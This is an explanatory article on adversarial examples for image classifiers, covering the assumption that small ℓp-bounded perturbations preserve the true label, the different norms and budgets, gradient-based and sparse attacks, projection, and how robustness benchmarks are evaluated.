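# Norm-bounded adversarial examples and the assumption that the true class does not change

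## What is an adversarial example, and who decides the correct answer?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel in a colour picture), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Much of this research relies on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so a digit classifier is a function f that turns any list of 784 numbers into one of ten digits. A training procedure adjusts f until its answers match the labels that people have given to a large set of example pictures. The builders then measure its accuracy on a test set, a separate collection of labelled pictures kept out of training.

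An adversarial example is an input built to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known kind adds a perturbation δ, a change to the pixel values, to a picture x that the classifier labels correctly, giving a new picture x + δ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled each one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and the altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

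To call that a mistake, someone has to know what the altered photograph shows, but nobody has labelled it. Most research on adversarial examples relies on the assumption that the alteration did not change the photograph's true class.

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used these categories for attacks on trained classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the usual vocabulary in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while in an untargeted attack any label other than "cat" will do. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals,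 while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels. The permitted changes range from alterations that no person could detect to inputs with no restriction at all. Most work on images limits the size of the change to at most ε, called the budget, using one of the measures of size known as ℓp norms. The pictures within that distance of x make up the ℓp ball around x.

### The oracle

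The broad definition of an adversarial example mentions neither small changes nor a starting picture. It covers any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it as an input x* with

f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

Here O is the oracle, which defines the true class of any input. For pictures, the oracle is in practice what people agree the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues simulated it by showing each picture to a group of people and accepting a label when more than 70% of them agreed on it.

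The oracle can also return "none of the classes", which Tramèr and colleagues call the garbage class. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know, likewise allow their ground-truth function to return no label. This option is necessary because most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and only a tiny fraction are pictures of anything recognisable. Classifiers generally lack this option. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal for a photograph of a car. The formula above, read literally, therefore makes every patch of static an adversarial example against every digit classifier, since f must return a digit and O returns none. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this result by requiring f to agree with O only on inputs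 to which O gives a class.

Even so, the definition is very hard to use, because an attack is a search and every step produces a new, unlabelled picture. In the version that Biggio and colleagues describe, the program works out which direction of change in the pixels would most reduce the classifier's score for the correct class, moves a short way in that direction, and repeats. If a step takes the picture outside the permitted distance, the program pulls it back to the edge.

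An attack that takes 100 search steps on each of 10,000 test pictures produces 1,000,000 candidate pictures. If people had to label every candidate, at five seconds each, the labelling would take nearly 1,400 hours for one attack on one model. This allows for only one person per picture, but an agreed judgement takes several.

If people check only the last picture of each search, the number of checks falls to 10,000. But the search depends on the model under attack, so each new model needs another 10,000 checks. The search would also have no human judgments to guide it, so it could change a 3 into a recognisable 7 and stop there, even though the classifier labels that picture correctly. Tramèr and colleagues, who used human judges, made 100 pictures for each norm they studied and tested every model on the same pictures, mainly because human labels are expensive.

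An attack produces new pictures, and only the oracle O can supply their true class. This creates the oracle problem, because the people who build a classifier f have no program that always gives the right label. As Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) explain in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone with direct access to O would not need to train f.

### Reusing the old label

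The usual way round the problem has three steps.

1. Start from a test picture x whose label y is already on file.
2. Allow only changes δ whose size is at most ε.
3. Give x + δ the label y.

After that, checking whether an attack succeeded doesn't require the oracle. The attack succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from y, and a computer can check this any number of times. Tramèr and colleagues call a picture that passes this check a sensitivity adversarial example, meaning one that lies within ε of a correctly classified x but receives a different prediction.

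The procedure relies on a label-preservation assumption, that O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ within the budget. This is a strong claim because it covers every picture in the ball, including those an attacker would have to work hard to find. A benchmark extends it to the balls around thousands of test pictures, usually with the same ε for all of them. In Dunn and colleagues' formal statement, a changed picture is a failing test case if the classifier's prediction on it differs from the original label and the limit on the change guarantees that the true label is still the original one. A computer can check the first condition, but the second is a premise, and in practice it depends on someone choosing an ε small enough that the change is nearly imperceptible.

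### Where the assumption came from

Both of the 2013 papers contain the assumption, and both contain pictures that put some strain on it.

Biggio and colleagues attacked a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, where each pixel ranges from 0 to 255. This is enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. In one version, the changed 3 looked only slightly like a 7, but the classifier still got it wrong. In another, they added a term that drew the search towards known examples of the other class. After 500 steps, it produced what they describe as a mixture of a 3 and a 7. A person asked to label this image might say 3, 7 or neither, and whether the classifier has erred depends on the answer.

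Szegedy and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of a change, but searched for the smallest one that would make the classifier return a chosen label. They expected a good classifier to resist such changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". A few pages later they make the weaker claim that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". Either claim holds for the altered images that the classifier labelled as ostriches, but both are harder to apply to another comparison in the paper. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left it at 51%. This is good evidence that the direction of a change matters far more to a classifier than its size. But Szegedy and colleagues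 say that the noisy digits are hardly readable, so the 51% counts answers as correct on images that a person might be unable to label.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, observed that earlier definitions had overlooked the oracle, the judge that decides the correct label. They added the condition that the oracle must give x and the changed picture the same label. They also made explicit the earlier work's assumption that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, so that a small enough step does not change its answer except at the borders between classes.

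That assumption is reasonable for human vision, but the three-step procedure requires a stronger one. Continuity implies that each picture away from a class border has some radius within which its label stays the same, but the radius may vary between pictures and may never be as large as ε. Wang and colleagues also measure distance by the features the oracle uses, not by pixels. A person reading a digit ignores the background, so two pictures can be far apart in pixels but identical in the features used to read them.

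Wang and colleagues mention research on malicious PDF files in which the oracle is a virtual machine that opens the altered file and checks whether it does harm. Images are harder because no comparable test exists for deciding whether a smudged digit is still a 3.

### The same problem in software testing

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before there were adversarial examples. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect program behaviour. Testers can generate millions of inputs automatically, but without a full specification of the program, a person has to decide whether each output is right. Barr and colleagues call this the human oracle cost problem.

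One answer is to check relations between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether the reported distance is right. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a. A faulty program reports a distance of 34 from c to a, and running it from a to c gives a different distance, which exposes the fault even though the tester never learns the true distance. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) describes these relations as necessary properties that testers commonly take from the program's specification.

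"Small change, same class" has the form of a metamorphic relation, but its justification differs from that of the rule about routes. The route rule follows from what distance means in a two-way network, and Chen and colleagues note that it fails when links run one way only. The rule about pictures is a claim about what people see and doesn't follow from any specification, so it may hold for one picture and fail for another at the same ε. Where it fails, the test marks a classifier as faulty for correctly predicting the new class and passes one that still predicts the old class.

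Software testing researchers have checked whether generated pictures keep their original label. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to judge pictures from five test generation tools, all of which reuse the label of the starting picture. Automated checkers judged 84% of the generated pictures valid, meaning recognisable as belonging to the task, but the pictures did not always keep the expected label. Only two of the five tools alter pixels directly, so the study does not measure how often labels change within ℓp balls, but it does show that the assumption can be tested. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, a 2024 comparison of newer tools, treats label preservation as a separate research question.

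How much a wrong label matters depends on what the test is for. Dunn and colleagues use an image generator to alter the shape, colour and position of objects. In their earlier experiments, people judged that about 80% of the resulting tests had kept their label, which Dunn and colleagues consider high enough to reveal faults. That seems right, since an engineer can look at each failure and discard those with wrong labels. Wrong labels are a bigger problem in a benchmark, because they directly affect the score.

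### Robust accuracy, adversarial training and certified defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still assigns to their original label under every allowed perturbation. In practice, researchers can only report the share that keep that label under every attack they have tried.

If a classifier labels nine of ten test pictures correctly, its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Suppose an attack then finds changes within the budget that alter the prediction on three of the nine. These three count as failures without anyone looking at the changed pictures, which leaves six and a robust accuracy of 60%. (The picture that was wrong from the start also counts as a failure, because making no change is one of the allowed changes.) A second attack, counted the same way, breaks two pictures, one of which the first attack had already broken, so robust accuracy falls to 50%. A third attack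 might lower it again, so a score obtained this way is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

Adversarial training is meant to raise the score by attacking the model during training and adding the resulting pictures to the training data, each with the label of its original. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST to improve ordinary accuracy, using a pool of adversarial examples that they kept refreshing. They got test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with a standard form of regularisation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that the method was not practical at the time because each round of training required a computationally intensive search. Adversarial training also uses too many pictures for people to label, so it depends on the label-preservation assumption at least as heavily as testing does.

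A certified defence replaces the search with a proof that the classifier's prediction is the same at every point of the ball around a given picture x. No attack within the budget can then change the prediction, including attacks not yet invented. Tramèr and colleagues discuss an MNIST model with a certificate for 87% of test pictures at ε = 0.4, where ε limits the change to each pixel and 0.4 is two fifths of the way from black to white. The proof concerns only the classifier f, so it would still hold if some of the pictures in the ball showed a different digit.

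## How does a bound under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ define the allowed changes?

A budget ε limits the size of a perturbation δ, where size can mean the largest change to any one value, the total of all the changes, or the number of values that change. Each definition gives a different ball of allowed pictures around the original.

A perturbation is a list of n numbers, δ₁ to δₙ, one for each number in the picture. For any p from 1 upwards, its ℓp norm is

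‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance between the two pictures. As p grows, the largest absolute change dominates the sum, and in the limit the ℓ∞ norm equals that change.

The size of a set of changes depends on the norm. Under ℓ1, one change of 0.4 is as large as four changes of 0.1. Under ℓ2, which squares each change before adding, it is as large as sixteen changes of 0.1. Under ℓ∞, the number of changes makes no difference, so an attacker who may change one value by 0.1 may change all of them by 0.1. An ℓ∞ bound therefore permits faint changes across the whole picture but no conspicuous spot, while an ℓ1 bound permits a few very large changes or many tiny ones.

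For an image with only two pixels, δ is a point in the plane. The ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its four tips on the axes. With three pixels, they become a cube, a solid sphere and an octahedron. A perturbation at a corner of the square or cube changes every value by the full ε, while one at a tip of the diamond or octahedron changes a single value by ε and leaves the others unchanged.

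ℓ0 counts the entries of δ that are not zero. People often call it a norm, but doubling a perturbation must double its norm, and changing five values by 0.2 instead of 0.1 leaves the count at five. The formula above doesn't cover it either, because 1/p has no value at p = 0. (The name comes from dropping the outer power. Any non-zero number raised to a power close to 0 is close to 1, so the sum then approaches the count.) For two pixels and a budget of one change, the ℓ0 "ball" is a cross made of the two axes. Halfway between a change to the left pixel and a change to the right pixel lies a change to both, which is outside the set. A ball under a true norm has no such gaps, and this is one reason why attacks under ℓ0 need methods of their own.

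Mathematically, p need not be 1, 2 or ∞. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tried values of p between 1 and 2 on four image datasets. They chose each budget so that the attack cut a model's accuracy to a third, then measured how concentrated and how smooth the perturbations were. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance of concentration and smoothness, though the best value varied with the model and the images. They also consider ℓ0 too strict as a measure of concentration, since it counts an invisible change the same as a change from black to white.

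### Colour channels and the range from 0 to 1

An ℓ0 budget of 20 is ambiguous for a colour picture, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. If the limit applies to values, as in Duhme and colleagues' definition, the attacker may change 20 numbers. If it applies to pixels, the attacker may give 20 pixels any colour, which can change 60 numbers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that change few pixels, counts pixels. This allows every change that the limit on values allows, and more, because any 20 values lie in at most 20 pixels. Two robust accuracies at "ℓ0 = 20" are comparable only if both use the same count.

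The changed picture must also keep every value between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1. The attacker can therefore choose any picture in the part of the ball that lies inside the box of valid pictures, [0, 1]ⁿ. Under ℓ0, this box is the only limit on how far each chosen value can move.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the box also matters a great deal under ℓ1. At a tip of the ℓ1 ball for the paper's budget of 12, one value changes by 12. No value in a valid picture can change by more than 1, so using the whole budget means changing at least 12 values. For a picture with random values, Croce and Hein calculate that the most effective single step changes more than 24 values, because a random value can move only 0.5 on average in a given direction.

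### The usual budgets on one picture

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, for a total of 3,072 values. The usual budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1. Croce and Hein give these figures, as does *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to measure robustness across many budgets.

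Suppose an attacker changes every value by 8/255, or eight brightness steps. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.0314. Its ℓ2 size is 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and its ℓ1 size is 0.0314 × 3,072, or about 96. It just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but it is more than three times the ℓ2 budget and eight times the ℓ1 budget. The table compares it with four other changes to the same picture.

| Change | Values changed | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
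|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every value by 0.009 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Four pixels from black to white | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Every value by 0.0039 | 3,072 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.0039 |
| Usual budget | none | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

An attacker can always use an entire ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on one value, because any number between 0 and 1 can move by at least 0.5 in one direction. That change is sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. The same budget spread evenly changes each value by 2.3 brightness steps, which is well within the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ1 budget of 12 can turn four black pixels white or move every value by just under one brightness step.

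Each of the three balls allows some change that the other two forbid. The ℓ2 size of a perturbation lies between its ℓ∞ size and √n times its ℓ∞ size, and its ℓ1 size lies between its ℓ2 size and √n times its ℓ2 size. These ranges widen as pictures get larger. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that models usually receive at 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388. Scionis and colleagues use ImageNet budgets of 4/255 under ℓ∞, 3.0 under ℓ2 and 40 under ℓ1. A change of 4/255 in every value has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,360. The ℓ2 budget of 3.0 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white.

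All four measures ignore position, so shuffling the entries of δ does not change its size under any of them. Twelve altered values scattered over a background therefore count the same as twelve that form a line, though the line is much more likely to change what a person sees.

### Smallest change or largest loss

An attacker can search a ball in two ways. A minimum-norm attack, like Szegedy and colleagues' search, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. In Scionis and colleagues' version the task is to

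minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

A fixed-budget attack keeps within ε and makes the classifier do as badly as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this form at the centre of both attack and training. With the pixel limits written out, the task is to

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

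Here L is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. It rises as the classifier gives the label y a lower probability. In both forms, y is the original picture's label, so neither search uses the oracle.

A minimum-norm attack yields more information per picture than a fixed-budget attack. If it finds a successful perturbation of size 0.3, the model fails on that picture at every budget from 0.3 upwards. Running it on all the test pictures therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε instead of a single point. The attack may miss the smallest successful perturbation, so the curve, like any measured robust accuracy, is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

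Another weakness of the fixed-budget form is that a high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 on one picture and gives each of the other labels about 0.08. The prediction is correct, and the usual loss is 1.20. On another picture, the model gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55. This prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. Some attacks therefore use the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The margin is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong.

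### The gradient-sign step

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the picture. This is a list of n numbers that gives, for each value in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* turned it into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(g).

Each value goes up by ε if its gradient is positive and down by ε if its gradient is negative. The result is a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, unless keeping values between 0 and 1 makes some of the changes smaller than ε.

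A linear model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. The most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball changes every value by the full ε, in whichever direction pushes the sum toward the wrong answer. If there are n values and their weights have an average magnitude of m, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. With ε = 8/255 and 3,072 values, the shift is about 96 times m, although no value has moved by more than eight brightness steps. Random noise of the same ℓ∞ size shifts the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel out.

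The paper argued that the same step works on neural networks because they behave linearly enough, and its experiments supported this. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the step raised the error of a linear classifier of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered this way. Training a network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel hardly helped, as its error on gradient-sign examples was still 86.2%.

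The sign rule gives the best step only under ℓ∞. For a picture of three values with the gradient (0.2, −3, 0.01), the best ℓ∞ step is (ε, −ε, ε), which changes the third value by the full ε though it hardly affects the loss. Under ℓ2, the best step is proportional to the gradient, about (0.07ε, −1.00ε, 0.003ε). Under ℓ1, it is (0, −ε, 0), because changing the value with the largest gradient in magnitude raises the loss most per unit of change. Croce and Hein derive all three rules, and for ℓ1 they add the correction for the box. If the second value can fall by only 0.4, the step lowers it by 0.4 and applies the rest of ε to the value with the next largest gradient.

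### Projected gradient descent

A network is not exactly linear, so the gradient changes as the picture changes and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent repeats short steps, much as Biggio and colleagues' search does, with a new gradient each time. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry and colleagues use, each step replaces the current picture x′ with

Π(x′ + α · sign(g)),

where α is the step length and Π is the projection, the operation that replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, since the attack makes the loss itself go up.)

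The search often begins at a random point in the ball, because different starting points can lead to different results. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of five pictures from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. The end points lay far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their runs support this for ℓ∞, though they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

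The projection depends on the measure. Suppose a step produces the perturbation (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1), and ignore the pixel limits for now.

- **ℓ∞: clipping.** The program cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 0.3 the result is (0.3, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1).
- **ℓ2: rescaling.** The program multiplies the whole perturbation by ε divided by its length. The length here is 1.05, so with ε = 0.5 the result is about (0.43, −0.24, 0.09, 0.05), and the proportions stay the same.
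- **ℓ1: soft thresholding.** The program moves every entry towards zero by the same amount λ and sets any entry smaller than λ to zero. It chooses λ so that the total comes to ε. With ε = 1, λ is 0.2 and the result is (0.7, −0.3, 0, 0).
- **ℓ0: keeping the k largest entries.** The program leaves those entries alone and sets the others to zero. With k = 2 the result is (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). If the budget counts pixels, the program ranks pixels by the combined size of their three changes.

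*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the ℓ2 rescaling rule and a way to find the ℓ1 threshold λ by sorting the entries. Unlike rescaling, soft thresholding sets small entries to exactly zero, so ℓ1 attacks tend to leave most of a picture unchanged.

The box complicates projection because the nearest point must lie in both the ball and the box. Early attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For ℓ∞, these two steps give the nearest point in either order, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves. For ℓ2, projecting and then clipping always gives an allowed picture, but not always the nearest one. For ℓ0, *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) clips to the box first and then selects the entries to keep.

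The shortcut does the most harm under ℓ1. Take the same perturbation and a budget of 1, but suppose the first value is already 0.8, so it can rise by only 0.2. Soft thresholding gives (0.7, −0.3, 0, 0), and clipping then reduces this to (0.2, −0.3, 0, 0), which uses only half the budget. The exact projection, (0.2, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1), uses all of it. An attack that uses the shortcut cannot reach parts of the set it should search. Croce and Hein found that the exact projection improved almost every ℓ1 attack they tried, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated robustness under ℓ1.

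### Attacks that change few pixels

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the saliency-map attack, which ranks the input values by their effect on the output and changes the most influential ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation, and its ℓ0 version prunes that perturbation to fewer pixels. The elastic-net attack adds an ℓ1 term to the quantity it minimises. Two recent sparse attacks are σ-zero, which replaces the ℓ0 count with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient, and Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and keeps the swaps that help.

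Gradients are less reliable under an ℓ0 bound because they predict the effect of small changes, and a pixel's colour can change by a large amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested these predictions partway through attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It compared how much the gradient predicted that changing one more pixel would lower the margin with the actual effect. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

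The attack in that paper uses the gradient only to suggest which pixels to swap and what colours to give them, and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. To see why this check matters, suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be useful. A blind search that accepts every move would succeed at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements would need about 300 steps. In the experiments, the attack failed on 9 to 29 more test pictures in every hundred when it accepted every suggestion.

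The usual test for this kind of robustness combines three attacks and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. In 17 of the 18 main comparisons, a single new attack was stronger than the combination or within one percentage point of it, while using less than half the maximum computation.

### How concentrated does an ℓ1 attack need to be?

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but not how the attack distributes it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether successful ℓ1 attacks depend on a few very large changes. They kept the ℓ1 budget and also capped the change to any single value, which restricted the search to the intersection of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball. Their main ℓ1 budgets were 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, smaller than the usual 12 and 40. They ran three attacks on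 each of six ordinary models.

Large changes were mostly unnecessary. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under a cap of 32/255 or tighter. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the median loss in success rate was 3%. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. One attack on an ImageNet model succeeded on 89% of pictures without a cap and on 85% when no value could change by more than 4/255.

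Shirian and colleagues checked whether the capped attacks looked less concentrated only because they used less of the budget. They reran uncapped attacks, setting each budget to the amount that a successful capped attack had used. On CIFAR-10 the median largest change was still 0.31 without the cap and 0.06 with it. So uncapped attacks tend to find concentrated perturbations even where spread-out ones would work nearly as well.

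An attack has to apply the cap throughout its search. When Shirian and colleagues ran one attack without a cap and then clipped its result to 16/255, its success rate on a CIFAR-10 model was 3.8%. Enforcing the same cap at every step raised the rate by 88 percentage points. Clipping afterwards only discards the change above the cap, whereas a search under the cap can shift that change to other values.

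Results for adversarially trained models varied much more. On two models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, one method met the 95% standard only without a cap. A second method met the standard on the same models with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, so the first result may not mean that training had blocked attacks that spread small changes widely. The second method also fooled one of the models on only 6% of the pictures, so there is little evidence for any general rule.

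Such searches can miss successful perturbations that the bound allows. On an ImageNet model, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so adding the cap cannot increase the share of pictures that have a successful perturbation. The uncapped search must therefore have missed some successful perturbations within its own ball.

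### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Evaluators combine several attacks because any single one can fail to find a successful perturbation that exists. The best-known combination is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that measures robust accuracy at one chosen ε. Scionis and colleagues built an alternative from minimum-norm attacks. For each picture, they keep the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in the set, then use the sizes of these perturbations to plot the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. They chose the attacks using 17 robust models and tested the result on 13 others. The largest version uses up to 12,000 passes through the model for each picture.

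On whole curves, this version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. The comparison somewhat favours the new method. AutoAttack does not produce curves, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. They also scored both methods against the best results from their own pool of minimum-norm attacks.

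The new set and AutoAttack were closer in strength at the usual single budgets. Under ℓ2, the new set was at least as strong on all 13 models and lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. The largest drop was on an ImageNet model, from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. Under ℓ1, the new set was at least as strong on 10 models and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average. Under ℓ∞, it was at least as strong on only 5 models and was 0.2 points weaker on average. AutoAttack is therefore still slightly better for measuring a single score under ℓ∞, which is what most of the field reports.

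The curves also show how much a ranking of models depends on the chosen budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. The ranking also depends on the norm, since the model that came first under ℓ∞ fell into the bottom half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve, which removes the need to pick one ε. But that area includes budgets large enough for attacks to succeed against every model in the pool, and the larger the budget, the less safe it is to assume that the image's true class is unchanged.

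## Why did researchers adopt norm bounds, and do they describe a real attacker?

The earliest argument for an ℓ∞ bound concerns how digital images are stored. An ordinary image file records each value as one of 256 brightness levels and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that a classifier should therefore assign x and x + δ the same class if every entry of δ is smaller than that. The claim is limited to problems with well-separated classes and to an ε so small that the camera or the file would discard the change.

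Within those limits, the argument doesn't need an oracle. If saving the picture erases the change, x and x + δ become the same file, so they must have the same class.

The paper's ImageNet example changed each value by about one brightness step, which is at the edge of what this argument covers. Its other experiments went well beyond that. On MNIST, ε was 0.25, or about 64 steps. A footnote gives a separate reason for that number. MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to cope with values that vary within a range of width 0.5. A blank pixel can rise to 0.25 and an inked one can fall to 0.75, which still leaves half the scale between them. The footnote adds that people read such digits without difficulty, but it cites no study. For CIFAR-10, the paper used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed pictures whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not directly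 comparable with today's 8/255.

Mądry and colleagues used the familiar budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and they called the ℓ∞ ball a natural choice, citing the gradient-sign paper. They left richer notions of similarity to future research. In the main text, they give no reason for either number and describe no test of them on people. Tramèr and colleagues published their work with human judges three years later.

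Mądry and colleagues did comment on the size of changes in two places. They objected to an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, because anyone who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Their own budget of 0.3 preserves some contrast, since a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7. But this is a weak guarantee that the digit stays recognizable, because an attacker chooses where to put the changes and could use them to suggest a different digit. Mądry and colleagues also observed that ℓ2 changes of size 4.5 on MNIST, against which their model kept fairly good accuracy, could confuse even a person.

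The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is harder to trace. Mądry and colleagues experimented on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the gradient-sign paper's ImageNet example used one brightness step, not four. Neither paper gives a reason for 4/255, and the argument from storage precision doesn't justify a change that large.

### What a fixed bound makes possible

There are good reasons to fix a bound, even if the particular numbers are poorly justified. The most practical is that nobody has to label the perturbed inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares adversarial training to a method in which a model asks a person to label new points, but with the person replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". A network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of digits perturbed by the gradient-sign method, down from 89.4%. Its average error on ordinary digits was 0.78%,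 compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. If many of the copied labels had been wrong, accuracy on ordinary digits would probably have fallen.

A fixed set of changes also gives training a precise goal. Mądry and colleagues write it as

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all δ in S.

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The maximum is the fixed-budget attack, and the minimum is the trainer's search for a model that does well even against that attack. If the loss is close to zero for every allowed change to a picture, no attack within S can fool the model on that picture. Much of the earlier work defended against one attack at a time and could not give this guarantee.

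The formula also leads to a training method. Danskin's theorem shows that, for sufficiently smooth functions, the gradient at the most damaging perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. This supports adversarial training, which computes each training step on the perturbed picture. The networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack only approximates the worst case, but the worst-case loss fell consistently in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their MNIST model kept 89.3% accuracy and their CIFAR-10 model 45.8%. An ordinary MNIST network's accuracy had fallen to 6.4% under a single gradient-sign step.

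Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also argue, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that without a stated threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If a defence's designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, one successful change of size 1.4 counts against that claim. A successful ℓ∞ attack may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

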